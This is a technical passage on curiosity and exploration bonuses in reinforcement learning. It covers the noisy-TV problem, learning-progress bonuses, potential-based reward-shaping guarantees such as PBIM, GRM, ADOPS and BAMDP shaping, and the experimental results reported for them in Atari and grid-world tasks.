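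In games, seeking novelty often earns task reward too. Programs trained only on curiosity rewards scored better than random play in roughly 70% of 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers deliberately lead players from one new thing to the next. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, these programs did worse than random.

### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

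A count-based bonus shrinks with each visit to a state, so it eventually becomes too small to keep the learner there. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a state with N visits gives a bonus of 0.1/√N per step. A learner that treats its current bonus as permanent therefore values staying there at 10/√N, which drops below 0.82, the value of the goal 20 steps away, after about 150 visits. With a bonus of 0.1/N, this takes only 13 visits. As all the counts grow, the proxy reward gets closer to the task reward.

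This only works if the program recognises a state it has visited before. White noise never repeats, so a program that counts exact images would count every image as a new state, and N would never grow.

The bonus can also fade too early. Pathak and colleagues trained a program on the first level of Super Mario Bros with curiosity as its only reward, then moved it to the third level. Without further training, it travelled an average distance of 319. After more training on the third level, again with only the curiosity reward, the average fell to 98. The program couldn't get past a difficult point, and the section before it had become familiar, so there was almost no bonus left and the program's policy slowly deteriorated.

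Some designers therefore want a bonus that persists. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) compares each state with the program's recent experience instead of its whole history, which encourages the program to keep revisiting every state in its environment. This prevents the collapse that happened in Mario, but a bonus that never runs out keeps competing with the task reward, as the television does.

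Rescaling can make a fading bonus more persistent. RND divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varies, to keep it on a consistent scale. If the copying errors all halve and the estimate catches up, the bonus returns to its old size. Designers can control the fading more directly by reducing β during training.

### Subtracting the noise

One remedy is to estimate the σ² in the error and subtract it, as a 2022 method called AMA (Aleatoric Mapping Agent) does. Its network outputs a variance estimate alongside each prediction, and the bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of that estimate. Once the network has fully learned the television, the two terms should cancel.

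They have to cancel very closely. In the television example, suppose the estimate is 10% too low. The remaining error is 0.1 per step, which gives a bonus of 0.01 after multiplying by β. Watching forever is then worth 1, which is still more than the 0.82 for reaching the goal. If the estimate is too high, the program loses reward for visiting noisy places where it still has something to learn.

Learning the variance also takes time. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared methods on a simple task with handwritten digits, in which one image was always followed by itself and another by a random digit. AMA's bonus fell to zero for both, but only after about 400 steps. Until then it was higher for the image followed by random digits, so a program using it would have been drawn to them.

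Other methods don't need to predict the noise. An *ensemble* trains several models on the same data and rewards disagreement between them. Given coin flips, the models should all learn to predict 0.5, so they stop disagreeing even though they are all still wrong. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) bases novelty on how many steps separate the current view from earlier ones. Firing a gadget changes the view, but the new view is only one step from the old one, so it doesn't count as novel. However, a newer method that also uses distance in time kept giving the random digits the larger bonus throughout Hou and colleagues' test.

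### Rewarding learning progress

An older idea is to reward improvement in the program's predictions instead of their error. Predictions of static stop improving after a while, so the program should stop earning reward for watching it. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure this improvement.

Hou and colleagues offer one, called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and ε is the logarithm of its mean squared error. The designer updates this network at regular intervals. The second network estimates what ε would have been before the latest update, for the same observation and action. The bonus is

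(expected ε before the update) − (actual ε after it).

For example, if an update reduces the error on some transition from 1 to 0.5, the bonus is log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69. On a television that the network can't learn any more about, the error is the same on average before and after the update, so the bonus averages zero. A single step can still give a positive or negative bonus, depending on whether that picture was easier or harder to predict than usual. Because the bonus uses logarithms, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.005 also gives 0.69, so a tiny improvement to an accurate prediction earns as much as a large improvement to a poor one.

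Hou and colleagues relate this bonus to *information gain*, which measures how far new data shifts a model's beliefs about its own parameters. They prove that, under their assumptions about the noise, the idealised bonus is at least 1/c times the information gain for some positive constant c, and that with one further condition it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. A large information gain therefore guarantees a large bonus, but the inequality doesn't rule out a large bonus when the gain is small. Calling the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as they do, overstates the result.

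They also tested seven methods in Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. In the noisy version, the program could take an action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table gives the share of 100 regions of position and speed that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
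| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance in time (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance between states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error, inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least when noise was added, but four of the other methods did better than LPM without noise. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also small compared with the spread between runs, which was 14.6 points for LPM. The prediction-error bonus fell the most, from 90.9% to 12.8%, with noise that the program could switch on itself, as in Burda and colleagues' maze. RND fell too, even though its target is deterministic, probably because random observations keep supplying inputs that the copying network hasn't trained on.

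LPM visited an average of 1,348 of the 2,176 reachable states in a 3D maze across one noise-free and two noisy versions, 7.6% more than the next best method. In Montezuma's Revenge, it started scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million.

A bonus for learning progress can still reward learning that doesn't help with the task. If a television showed a long, perfectly regular broadcast with thousands of patterns to learn, the network would keep improving until it had learned them all, and the program would keep earning a bonus for watching. *BAMDP Shaping* defines the value of information as the extra return that an ideal learner could get from it, so anything on television that has no bearing on the task has zero value. The paper also shows that curiosity bonuses can be rewritten in potential form to remove the incentive to keep watching.

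### Do the bonuses help across many games?

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested prediction-error bonuses on 14 Atari games that had been hard for earlier methods, and programs with a bonus learned significantly faster than programs that explored by making occasional random moves. Much of the later research focused on Montezuma's Revenge, and new bonuses often came with new learning algorithms and more training, so it was hard to tell what had caused the improvement.

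Taïga and colleagues separated these factors. They combined the learning algorithm Rainbow with each of four bonuses in turn (two kinds of pseudo-count, Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, and RND) and trained each combination for 200 million frames on 60 Atari games. For comparison, they ran Rainbow with occasional random moves and no bonus.

In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and the older pseudo-counts all reached about 5,000 points, far ahead of random moves. In six other games known for difficult exploration, none of the bonuses was visibly better than random moves, and in Gravitar they were all worse. Across the whole set, the bonuses helped in a few games and hurt by about as much in others. Some of the differences were very large. In the scores after 50 million frames, one of the pseudo-count bonuses raised Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 but lowered Robotank from 62 to 5, and RND lowered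 Chopper Command from 6,438 to 2,087.

To address the possible objection that they had chosen the weights to suit Montezuma's Revenge, Taïga and colleagues chose new weights for two of the bonuses using five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the overall result was the same. Training for a billion frames didn't change it either. In the hard games most scores levelled off and some fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge clearly benefited.

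The best weights were mostly small, ranging from 0.1 for one of the pseudo-counts to 0.00005 for RND, a factor of 2,000. The bonuses come in different units, so the weights aren't directly comparable with each other or with the 0.008 in the television example. But they show that a designer can't simply reuse a β that works for one bonus with another.

The comparison isn't quite fair to RND. Taïga and colleagues tested its bonus without the separate value estimates and other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it, and with about a tenth of the training. They also suggest that Rainbow may have made the bonuses redundant, though a weaker learner might still benefit from them. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most informative moments more often, so it can learn from a rare event without having to repeat it.

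NoisyNets, a method with no bonus, gave the most consistent improvement. It adds random variation to the network's weights, so the program tries different behaviour while still training on the game's score. It did worse than most of the bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, but it was the only method that clearly beat random moves across the 60 games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, attributes this consistency to NoisyNets optimising the true reward rather than a proxy.

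## Extending the guarantee to learned bonuses

The 1999 theorem covers bonuses that are differences between fixed potentials. A curiosity bonus changes as its predictor learns. Even if the predictor were frozen, the bonus would still not be a difference between potentials. It is a squared error, which is never negative, so the bonuses collected around a loop add up instead of cancelling.

Since 2012, researchers have extended the theorem to more kinds of bonus. Each extension needs extra assumptions, and one of them turned out to be wrong.

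### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential vary with time. If Φₜ is the potential at time t, the bonus for a move from s to s' is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s).

The program receives the potential of s' as it stands on arrival, and its next move subtracts the same number. The sum therefore still telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀), which no policy can change. As Bahrpeyma points out, the argument doesn't depend on why the potential changed. A designer can update the potential from the learner's value estimates, from human feedback or on a timetable.

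The timing does matter, though, when designers shrink a bonus during training, as they often do. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a side square next to the start has a potential of 2, while every other square has 0. The program steps onto the side square when the bonus has a weight of 1, and the designer halves the weight before the program steps off. If the weight multiplies the bonus, the program earns 1.8 by stepping on and loses 1 by stepping off, or 0.9 after discounting, so it gains 0.9 from a pointless trip. Devlin and Kudenko's formula puts the weight inside the potential instead. The side square then has a potential of 1 for both the arrival and the departure, so the program earns 0.9, loses 0.9 after discounting and gains nothing overall.

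The theorem also needs the potentials to stay within fixed bounds. According to *BAMDP Shaping*, the original proof doesn't cover tasks divided into episodes. In those tasks, the designer must also fix the potential of the final state, usually at zero. Under these conditions, the bonus preserves the ranking of all policies from a given start and, in games with several learners, the equilibria. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a designer can't reproduce the effect of a changing potential by choosing different starting values.

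One safe way to use curiosity is therefore to let Φₜ(s) be the current prediction error at s. The program then earns a bonus for moving somewhere less familiar and loses it on leaving. Unlike the usual curiosity bonus, this one gives no reward for staying in a novel place. A designer who already has a bonus that works may want to keep it and add the guarantee.

### A conversion that did not work

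Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert almost any reward into potential form. They had in mind an expert who gives the program advice, such as +1 for each move the expert approves of. Call this advice E. Alongside its usual Q-values, the program learns a second table Φ(s, a), using −E as the reward. Once learning has settled, the entries satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s', a'),

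where a' is the next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a). The bonus has the potential form and also equals the advice.

This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the bonus lowers each action's Q-value by its own amount, Φ(s, a), and this can change which action looks best. Wiewiora and two colleagues had already dealt with this in 2003 for fixed potentials by having the program add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that for a changing potential, the program should add back the initial value, Φ₀(s, a). If the table of potentials starts at zero, no correction is needed.

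Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The bonuses from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the table at time t, so the initial value is the right correction only for the first action. A simpler sign of the error is that once the table has settled, the bonus equals E, so the program is training on R + E, the same reward that the conversion was supposed to make safe.

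Behboudian and colleagues tested the 2015 method on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and an expert who gave +1 for moves away from the goal. A program next to the goal can earn 1 by entering it. If it steps away and back forever, the expert's rewards total 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10 after discounting, so staying out earns more under R + E. Averaged over 50 runs, the program using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more random exploration didn't help.

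Adding back the current Φₜ fixed the problem with bad advice, but with good advice the corrected program learned more slowly than one with no advice. Positive advice pushes the entries of Φ further and further below zero. The correction uses the latest entries, which are more negative than those used in the earlier bonuses, so it penalises the moves the expert recommended.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward. The program learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, then picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero and the advice no longer has any influence. PIES sped up learning with good advice and still found the optimal policy with bad advice. But in the two-by-two grid, the best-performing value of C was 50 for the good expert and 5 for the bad one,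 and a designer can't match C to the advice without knowing how good the advice is.

### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, began with an observation that makes the potential form look less special. Let Uₜ be the discounted total of all bonuses from time t to the end of the episode. Then Uₜ = Fₜ + γUₜ₊₁, which rearranges to

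Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁.

This is the potential form with Φₜ = −Uₜ. Any bonus at all therefore has the form, once the potential can depend on the future, and the form alone guarantees nothing. What matters is the part that remains after the sum telescopes. For an episode of N moves, the bonuses from time t onwards add up to

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ,

and the optimal policies are safe if the expected value of this remainder doesn't depend on the action at time t. An ordinary curiosity bonus fails the test, because its remainder is Uₜ, the whole future bonus.

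Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), changes only the last move. The program receives its usual bonus on every other move, and on the last one it pays everything back, adjusted for discounting:

F' on the last move = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

For example, suppose an episode has four moves, γ = 0.9, and the first three bonuses are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. Their discounted sum is 1.72. The fourth move is discounted by 0.9³ = 0.729, so a penalty of 1.72/0.729 = 2.36 on that move brings the discounted total to zero.

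At any point in the episode, part of the final deduction exactly cancels the bonuses still to come. The rest of the deduction is for bonuses the program has already collected, so nothing it does now can change that amount. The program therefore gains no net bonus from sitting in front of a television, however long it stays there.

Delaying the deduction that cancels the bonuses has side effects. The deduction grows with each move of delay, so with γ = 0.99 a bonus of 1 on the first of 640 moves becomes a deduction of about 615 on the last. The program may also learn at first that the places where episodes end are bad, which is a problem if one of them is the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore tried a second version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The adjusted bonuses are below zero roughly as often as above it, and the expected final deduction is zero.

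Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, let the designer choose when the program repays. Their Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) uses a number m(t, i), the share of the bonus from move i that the program repays on move t:

F'ₜ = Fₜ − Σ m(t, i) Fᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed over all moves i up to t.

The shares of each bonus that GRM subtracts must add up to 1, and GRM can't subtract any share before the program receives the bonus. Subtracting all the bonuses on the last move gives PBIM, while subtracting each one immediately leaves no bonus at all. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers exactly the potential-based bonuses that preserve the optimal policies.

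If each bonus is taken back one move later, the bonus at step t becomes Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/γ. In the previous section's example, with γ = 0.99, a television gave a bonus of 0.1 on every step, so the discounted total for watching forever was 10. Now the program gets 0.1 for the first step and about −0.001 for each later step, and the discounted total is 0.

### Bonuses that depend on later actions

Both proofs assume that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the program takes after receiving it. Forbes and colleagues call such a bonus *future-agnostic*. Curiosity and RND bonuses qualify, because they depend on what the program has already done and seen.

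The guarantee generally doesn't cover *empowerment* bonuses. These reward the program for being in states where its actions strongly influence what happens next, and they measure that influence partly from the actions it goes on to take. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the bonus for one move is 1 if the program goes left on the next move and 0 if it goes right. On that next move, the correction for the earlier bonus subtracts 1/0.9 = 1.11 from the program's reward if it goes left and nothing if it goes right. The subtraction was supposed to be the same for every action, but here it penalizes going left.

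Forbes and colleagues later removed this assumption with a method called ADOPS (2025). As Bahrpeyma describes it, ADOPS uses the learner's value estimates to adjust the bonus on every move, so that actions that are worse for the task remain worse once the bonus is added. Its proof instead requires that training settle on stable policies.

### A key, a door and a cliff

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM and GRM in DoorKey, a small grid world where the program must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The program has at most 640 moves and can see only part of the grid. The bonus for the nth visit to a square in the same episode was α/n, with visits counted separately with and without the key.

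This bonus can reward delay. Close to the goal, one wasted move reduces the program's return by about 1 − γ. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and staying for a second visit earns a bonus of only 0.0025. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the loss is 0.005 and the second visit earns 0.0125, so waiting is worthwhile until the fifth visit.

The table shows the average episode length at the end of training (shorter is better) and how long each program took to converge in the harder setting. "Centred" versions subtract the average bonus.

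| Bonus | Moves (α = 0.005, γ = 0.99) | Moves (α = 0.025, γ = 0.995) | Training steps to converge in the harder setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 | Did not converge |
| PBIM, centred | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, repaid after 1 move | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, repaid after 1 move, centred | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |
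| GRM, repaid after 10 moves | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| GRM, repaid after 10 moves, centred | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |

In the harder setting, the program with the ordinary bonus did delay finishing, taking 62 moves where others took about 36. Taking the bonus back after ten moves removed nearly all of the delay and also sped up training. Basic PBIM never learned the task, and the centred version still took 51 moves, even though the fastest route was optimal for its reward too. Taking the bonus back after one move without centring gave the shortest episodes in the table, but the same method failed completely when α was 0.02 instead of 0.025. The reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the game, not repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

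The second experiment tested whether a conversion could stop an unhelpful bonus from doing harm. The program had to move along a cliff edge to a goal, with a reward of −1 per move, −100 for falling and 100 for arriving. The best route takes 13 moves and scores 88. Without a bonus, a simple Q-learning program found it in about 500 episodes. With an RND bonus, its score took about 4,000 episodes to catch up, and it still settled on a slower route. Only the program without a bonus and the two that cancelled each bonus one move later found the best route in all ten runs. This was a harsh test of the bonus, because Forbes and colleagues made the RND network learn very slowly so that the distraction would last.

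Both tasks are tiny. In Montezuma's Revenge, according to Bahrpeyma, corrections of this kind did no better than exploration without shaping.

### Potentials over everything the learner has seen

Stuart Russell, who helped prove the 1999 theorem, wrote *BAMDP Shaping* with Aly Lidayan and Michael Dennis. The paper argues that when a bonus rewards gathering information, PBIM should not cancel all of it at the end of each episode, because a program that has explored half a maze still knows that half when the next episode starts.

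Their approach treats learning as a task in its own right. The program starts without knowing which of many possible tasks it faces. Its state in this larger problem is its current position plus its *history*, h, the full record of states, actions and rewards so far. A learning algorithm is then a policy that takes a history and gives an action. This larger problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP).

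The optimal algorithm is the one that earns the most on average while it learns, and it may never find the best policy. The paper's example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. There is a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush has better food, but crossing to it uses energy. The caterpillar should cross if γ is high, but if γ is low enough, it should stay on the weed, even though it will never learn whether the bush is better.

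The bonus has the familiar form, with a potential φ that depends on the history:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell prove that a bonus preserves the optimal learning algorithm in every problem of this kind if and only if it has this form. The proof follows the 1999 one, with histories in place of states. The bonuses over the program's whole life telescope to −φ(h₀), which no algorithm can change. Near-optimal algorithms also stay near-optimal.

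The theorem applies most directly to *meta-learning*, where an outer program trains a learning algorithm across many tasks. The paper's test used a two-armed slot machine in which one arm pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the learner gets ten pulls. Without a bonus, the outer program began with learners that switched arms too much and only gradually improved them. To encourage learners to stay with a winning arm, the researchers set φ to the number of pulls of whichever arm had paid out first. This sped up the improvement, and the outer program still reached the optimal strategy.

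Using the same count directly as a bonus failed. The bad arm sometimes pays out first (about 6% of the time for a learner that switches after every failure). The bonus then rewards the learner for pulling that arm until the end, regardless of what it pays. The outer program settled on learners that did this and never reached the optimal strategy.

### A weaker result for ordinary training

The theorem about learning algorithms isn't enough for most training, which evaluates a policy one episode at a time. Suppose a designer sets φ(h) to the latest prediction error, which is 1 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere. The added rewards cancel over the program's whole life. But if the program is watching television when an episode of 20 moves ends, with γ = 0.99, that episode's return goes up by 0.82. The matching deduction of 1 comes at the start of the next episode, when it is too late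 to make a different choice. Ordinary training would therefore teach the program to finish every episode in front of the television.

*BAMDP Shaping* shows that this problem is limited if φ never falls during training and has an upper limit. Within an episode of n moves starting at time t, the bonuses add up to γⁿφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ), and the policy can influence only the first term. Since φ can only rise towards a limit, it must eventually have almost no room left to rise, and then no policy can gain much by raising it. So for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which the best policy for the proxy reward is within ε of the best policy for the task. This is weaker than the 1999 guarantee, because bad policies can still be optimal for the proxy reward early in training, and the designer can't tell from it how long to wait.

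The paper's example is a row of 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 whenever the program pulls it. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With γ = 0.9, a program that has tried k levers gets a bonus of 0.9(k + 1) − k for a new lever and 0.9k − k for an old one, a difference of 0.9. Trying a new lever also lowers every later bonus by 0.1, and the discounted reductions add up to 0.9, which cancels the difference. Once the program has tried all 100 levers, the bonus is −10 whichever one it pulls.

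In 32 runs, programs with this bonus tried more levers on average than programs without one and still ended up pulling the right lever every time. The researchers also tried a bonus equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Pulling ten different levers in a row earns a bonus of about 23 per pull (using natural logarithms), more than the 10 from the right lever. Programs with the entropy bonus kept switching between the right lever and others.

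The −10 on every pull also shows why the proof only works if all episodes have the same length. The penalty does no harm when every policy receives it equally often. But if the program could end an episode early, it could avoid some of the penalties. To prevent this, the designer has to add the skipped bonuses to the final move.

That adjustment matters in Mountain Car, where an episode ends as soon as the car gets out of the valley. The reward is −1 per step for up to 200 steps, and the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The researchers tried three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom:

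| Bonus | Result over 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Current distance | The car travelled further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Ordinary potential equal to current distance | The optimal policy stayed the same, but learning was no better |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far (smoothed) | The car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it |

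The ordinary potential may have failed because the car has to roll back down to build up speed, and each time it does, it loses the bonus it just earned. The greatest distance reached so far never falls, so rolling back brings no extra penalty. That distance is also limited, because the valley has a fixed width.

Prediction error doesn't fit this condition, because it goes up and down. *BAMDP Shaping* therefore replaces the usual curiosity bonus with two parts. One is an ordinary potential over states, the error of a frozen model, which rewards the agent for entering unfamiliar places but not for staying there. The other is the best accuracy that the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of test moves. Watching television static can't keep improving that accuracy, so it stops earning the agent a bonus. The designer can replace the frozen model and the test moves from time to time,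 but not during an episode. This bonus has to be redesigned by hand and is no longer quite the one that Pathak and colleagues proposed, whereas PBIM and GRM work on an existing bonus as it is.

### What the potential depends on

Bahrpeyma's review examines which task each of these guarantees covers. If a potential depends only on the training step, the designer can add the step to the state and the usual argument works. The same argument works for a potential that depends on visit counts if the designer adds the counts to the state.

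The guarantee is harder to extend to a potential that depends on a neural network's weights, the current policy or the stored training data. The designer would have to add all of those to the state, creating an enormous process that describes the learner as well as its environment. Bahrpeyma warns that a proof of policy invariance in that larger process does not imply policy invariance in the original task. For example, the potential in the case of the television at the end of the episode is harmless for a learning algorithm over its whole life, but it harms a policy evaluated episode by episode, as in ordinary training.

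### Stale potentials in stored data

Many learners, including Rainbow, also train on stored moves, a technique called *experience replay*. This can break the cancellation if the potential has changed since a move was stored. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two neighbouring squares each had a potential of 1 when the program moved between them. The bonus was 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. As the learner's estimates improve, both potentials rise to 2. If the software updates the potential for the arrival but keeps the old one for the departure, the stored move now has a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. A learner that trains on such moves in both directions will value going back and forth forever at 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8.

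Updating both potentials avoids this. The bonus becomes 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, going back and forth is worth −2, and every other policy from that square has the same −2 added to its value. The 1999 theorem then applies to the data at that moment. But the correct Q-values in that square have dropped from 1 below their unshaped values to 2 below, and they will change again at the next update. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of different shaping problems, each safe on its own. None of the theorems shows that a neural network will learn well while the problem keeps changing.

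## Why an unchanged optimum does not protect an imperfect learner

The theorems compare the best policies for two rewards, but training ends with whatever policy a limited search has found, and in a hard task that policy is usually far from the best. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem for changing potentials does not establish whether a bonus speeds up or slows learning over a finite time, or by how much. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) adds that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of a task.

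Two bonuses with the same optimum can therefore produce very different behaviour. A bonus that changes the optimum can also give the better result if the learner would otherwise have stayed far from the original optimum. RND is not guaranteed to leave the optimum unchanged, but it more than tripled the score in Montezuma's Revenge compared with no bonus.

### The safe bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

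PBIM, GRM and PIES had all worked in small tasks. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested them in Montezuma's Revenge. They used RND as the bonus and trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They took most settings from the original RND experiments, which had clipped each gain in score to between −1 and 1, so that a gain of 2,000 points counted no more than a gain of 1,000. Clipping could itself change the optimal policy, so Forbes and colleagues divided the score by 1,000 instead.

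| Method | What the method does | Runs | Final score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM, basic and centred | Takes back all bonuses on the last move | 1 each | Never scored |
| GRM | Takes back each bonus one move later | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| GRM, centred | Also subtracts the average bonus | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| PIES | Fades the bonus to zero by halfway | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
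| ADOPS | Changes the bonus where it conflicts with the task | 20 | Higher (no p-value given) |
| ADOPES | Phases in the ADOPS correction | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES, half-size bonus | Does the same with a smaller bonus | 20 | Higher (no p-value given) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and the p-value for PIES was slightly above that.

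The baseline in every row is the uncorrected bonus, which had 20 runs of its own. The study shows that making the bonus safe lost some of its benefit. It has no runs without a bonus, so it doesn't show that GRM or PIES is worse than using no bonus.

The evidence for ADOPES is weaker than its p-value suggests. Forbes and colleagues compared three versions of their method with RND, and a common correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. All the results also come from one game.

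### A debt that grows by 1% a move

One run for each version of PBIM would normally be too few to conclude much, but here the cause of the failure is clear. PBIM's final deduction grows with every move of delay, and episodes in Montezuma's Revenge can be very long. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 after 1,000 moves costs

1 / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 23,000.

Discounted back to the first move, this deduction is worth exactly −1, and a perfect planner would treat it as −1. A neural network learning from experience has to fit the full 23,000, along with task rewards of about 1 for every 1,000 points. Episodes in the experiment could last 4,500 moves, by which point the deduction for a single early bonus is about 4 × 10¹⁹.

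Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of roughly this size in both PBIM runs. The programs almost immediately began choosing only one action, standing still, and so never explored. Centring the bonus didn't help. It makes the expected deduction zero, but any small difference between an early bonus and the average still grows by the same factor.

In the grid world where PBIM sped up learning, episodes lasted at most 640 moves. A discount factor closer to 1 would also make the deduction manageable. At γ = 0.999, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of only about 90 after 4,500 moves. But in the original RND experiments, raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 lowered the score.

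In single GRM runs with different delays, shorter delays gave consistently better results, which fits this explanation. The best delay was one move, which Forbes and colleagues then used for the full comparison.

### What the correction takes away

With a delay of one move, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of only 1.01, so very large deductions can't explain why GRM still did worse than plain RND. Forbes and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but the guarantee suggests a possible one.

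Suppose the program has not yet found any task reward and is choosing between two doors. One leads to a familiar room with no bonuses left, and the other to a new room with bonuses worth 1.6. Plain RND makes the second door better by 1.6. Under GRM, the total bonus from this point on depends only on the bonus the program has just received, so both doors have the same value. If the program's estimates are inaccurate, it may still favour the new room for a while, but this preference disappears as the estimates improve. In Montezuma's Revenge, the preference may disappear before the program finds the next reward.

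Forbes and colleagues make a similar point with a bonus equal to the task reward. Adding it doubles every reward, so it can't change the optimal policy. But its total depends on the program's actions, which GRM doesn't allow, so GRM would cancel the bonus and discard useful, harmless information.

PIES instead removes the bonus gradually. The original method left the reward unchanged, but Forbes and colleagues applied its fading weight to the RND bonus, lowering the weight from 1 to 0 over the first 15,000 updates, half of the training. The program did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. In theory, the second half of training was safe because the program was then learning from the task reward alone.

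The good start may have come from the smaller weight. Forbes and colleagues concluded that the usual weight of 1 was probably too high, and ADOPES learned faster when they halved the bonus. They reported no runs of plain RND at half weight, which might have been a stronger baseline than the one they used.

### Correcting only the conflicts

ADOPS (action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping) changes a bonus only when it would reverse the program's ranking of actions. It needs separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. It compares each action's task Q-value with the current policy's task value in the same state. If the action is worse for the task, ADOPS caps its combined value, including the bonus, just below the policy's combined value. Otherwise, it keeps the action's combined value at or above the policy's.

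For example, suppose the current policy has a task value of 1.0 and a bonus value of 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

| Action | Task Q-value | Bonus now and later | Total | Change made by ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Subtracts just over 0.3 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Adds 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | None |

Without the correction, the program would prefer A, even though B is better for the task. With the correction, A's total is just below B's total of 1.5. C already ranks below the policy's average, so its bonus doesn't change. The remaining bonuses can still differ between actions, so ADOPS allows some that GRM would cancel, including the one that doubles the task reward.

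The correction keeps B ahead of A but preserves almost none of its lead. B is better for the task by 0.2, but its final lead is only the small margin that ADOPS subtracts, which was one ten-millionth in the experiments. A potential-based bonus would have kept the full 0.2. An exact planner can act on a difference of one ten-millionth, but a neural network's errors are usually far larger than that.

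ADOPS also depends on estimates to decide which actions need correcting. Ideally it would use the values of the optimal policy, but the designer doesn't know these, so in practice it uses estimates for the current policy. If two actions are equally good for the task but the network slightly underestimates one of them, ADOPS will treat that action as a bad one and may cut its bonus. Such errors are most likely early in training, when the program has seen little or no task reward.

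The proof for the practical version first assumes exact values, then extends the result to estimates with limited error. It also assumes that training settles on a *stable* policy. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives another policy that is better under any mixture of the two. Stability is a reasonable assumption for a learner that has finished exploring, but a program that has never entered most of the rooms can't evaluate the actions that lead there.

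ADOPES, the best method in the study, allows for poor early estimates by giving the correction a weight that starts at 0 and rises to 1 during training. It therefore trained for nearly all of the run on a reward that the theorem didn't cover. Its success is evidence that the correction can help in practice, but not that it helps because it preserves the optimum.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

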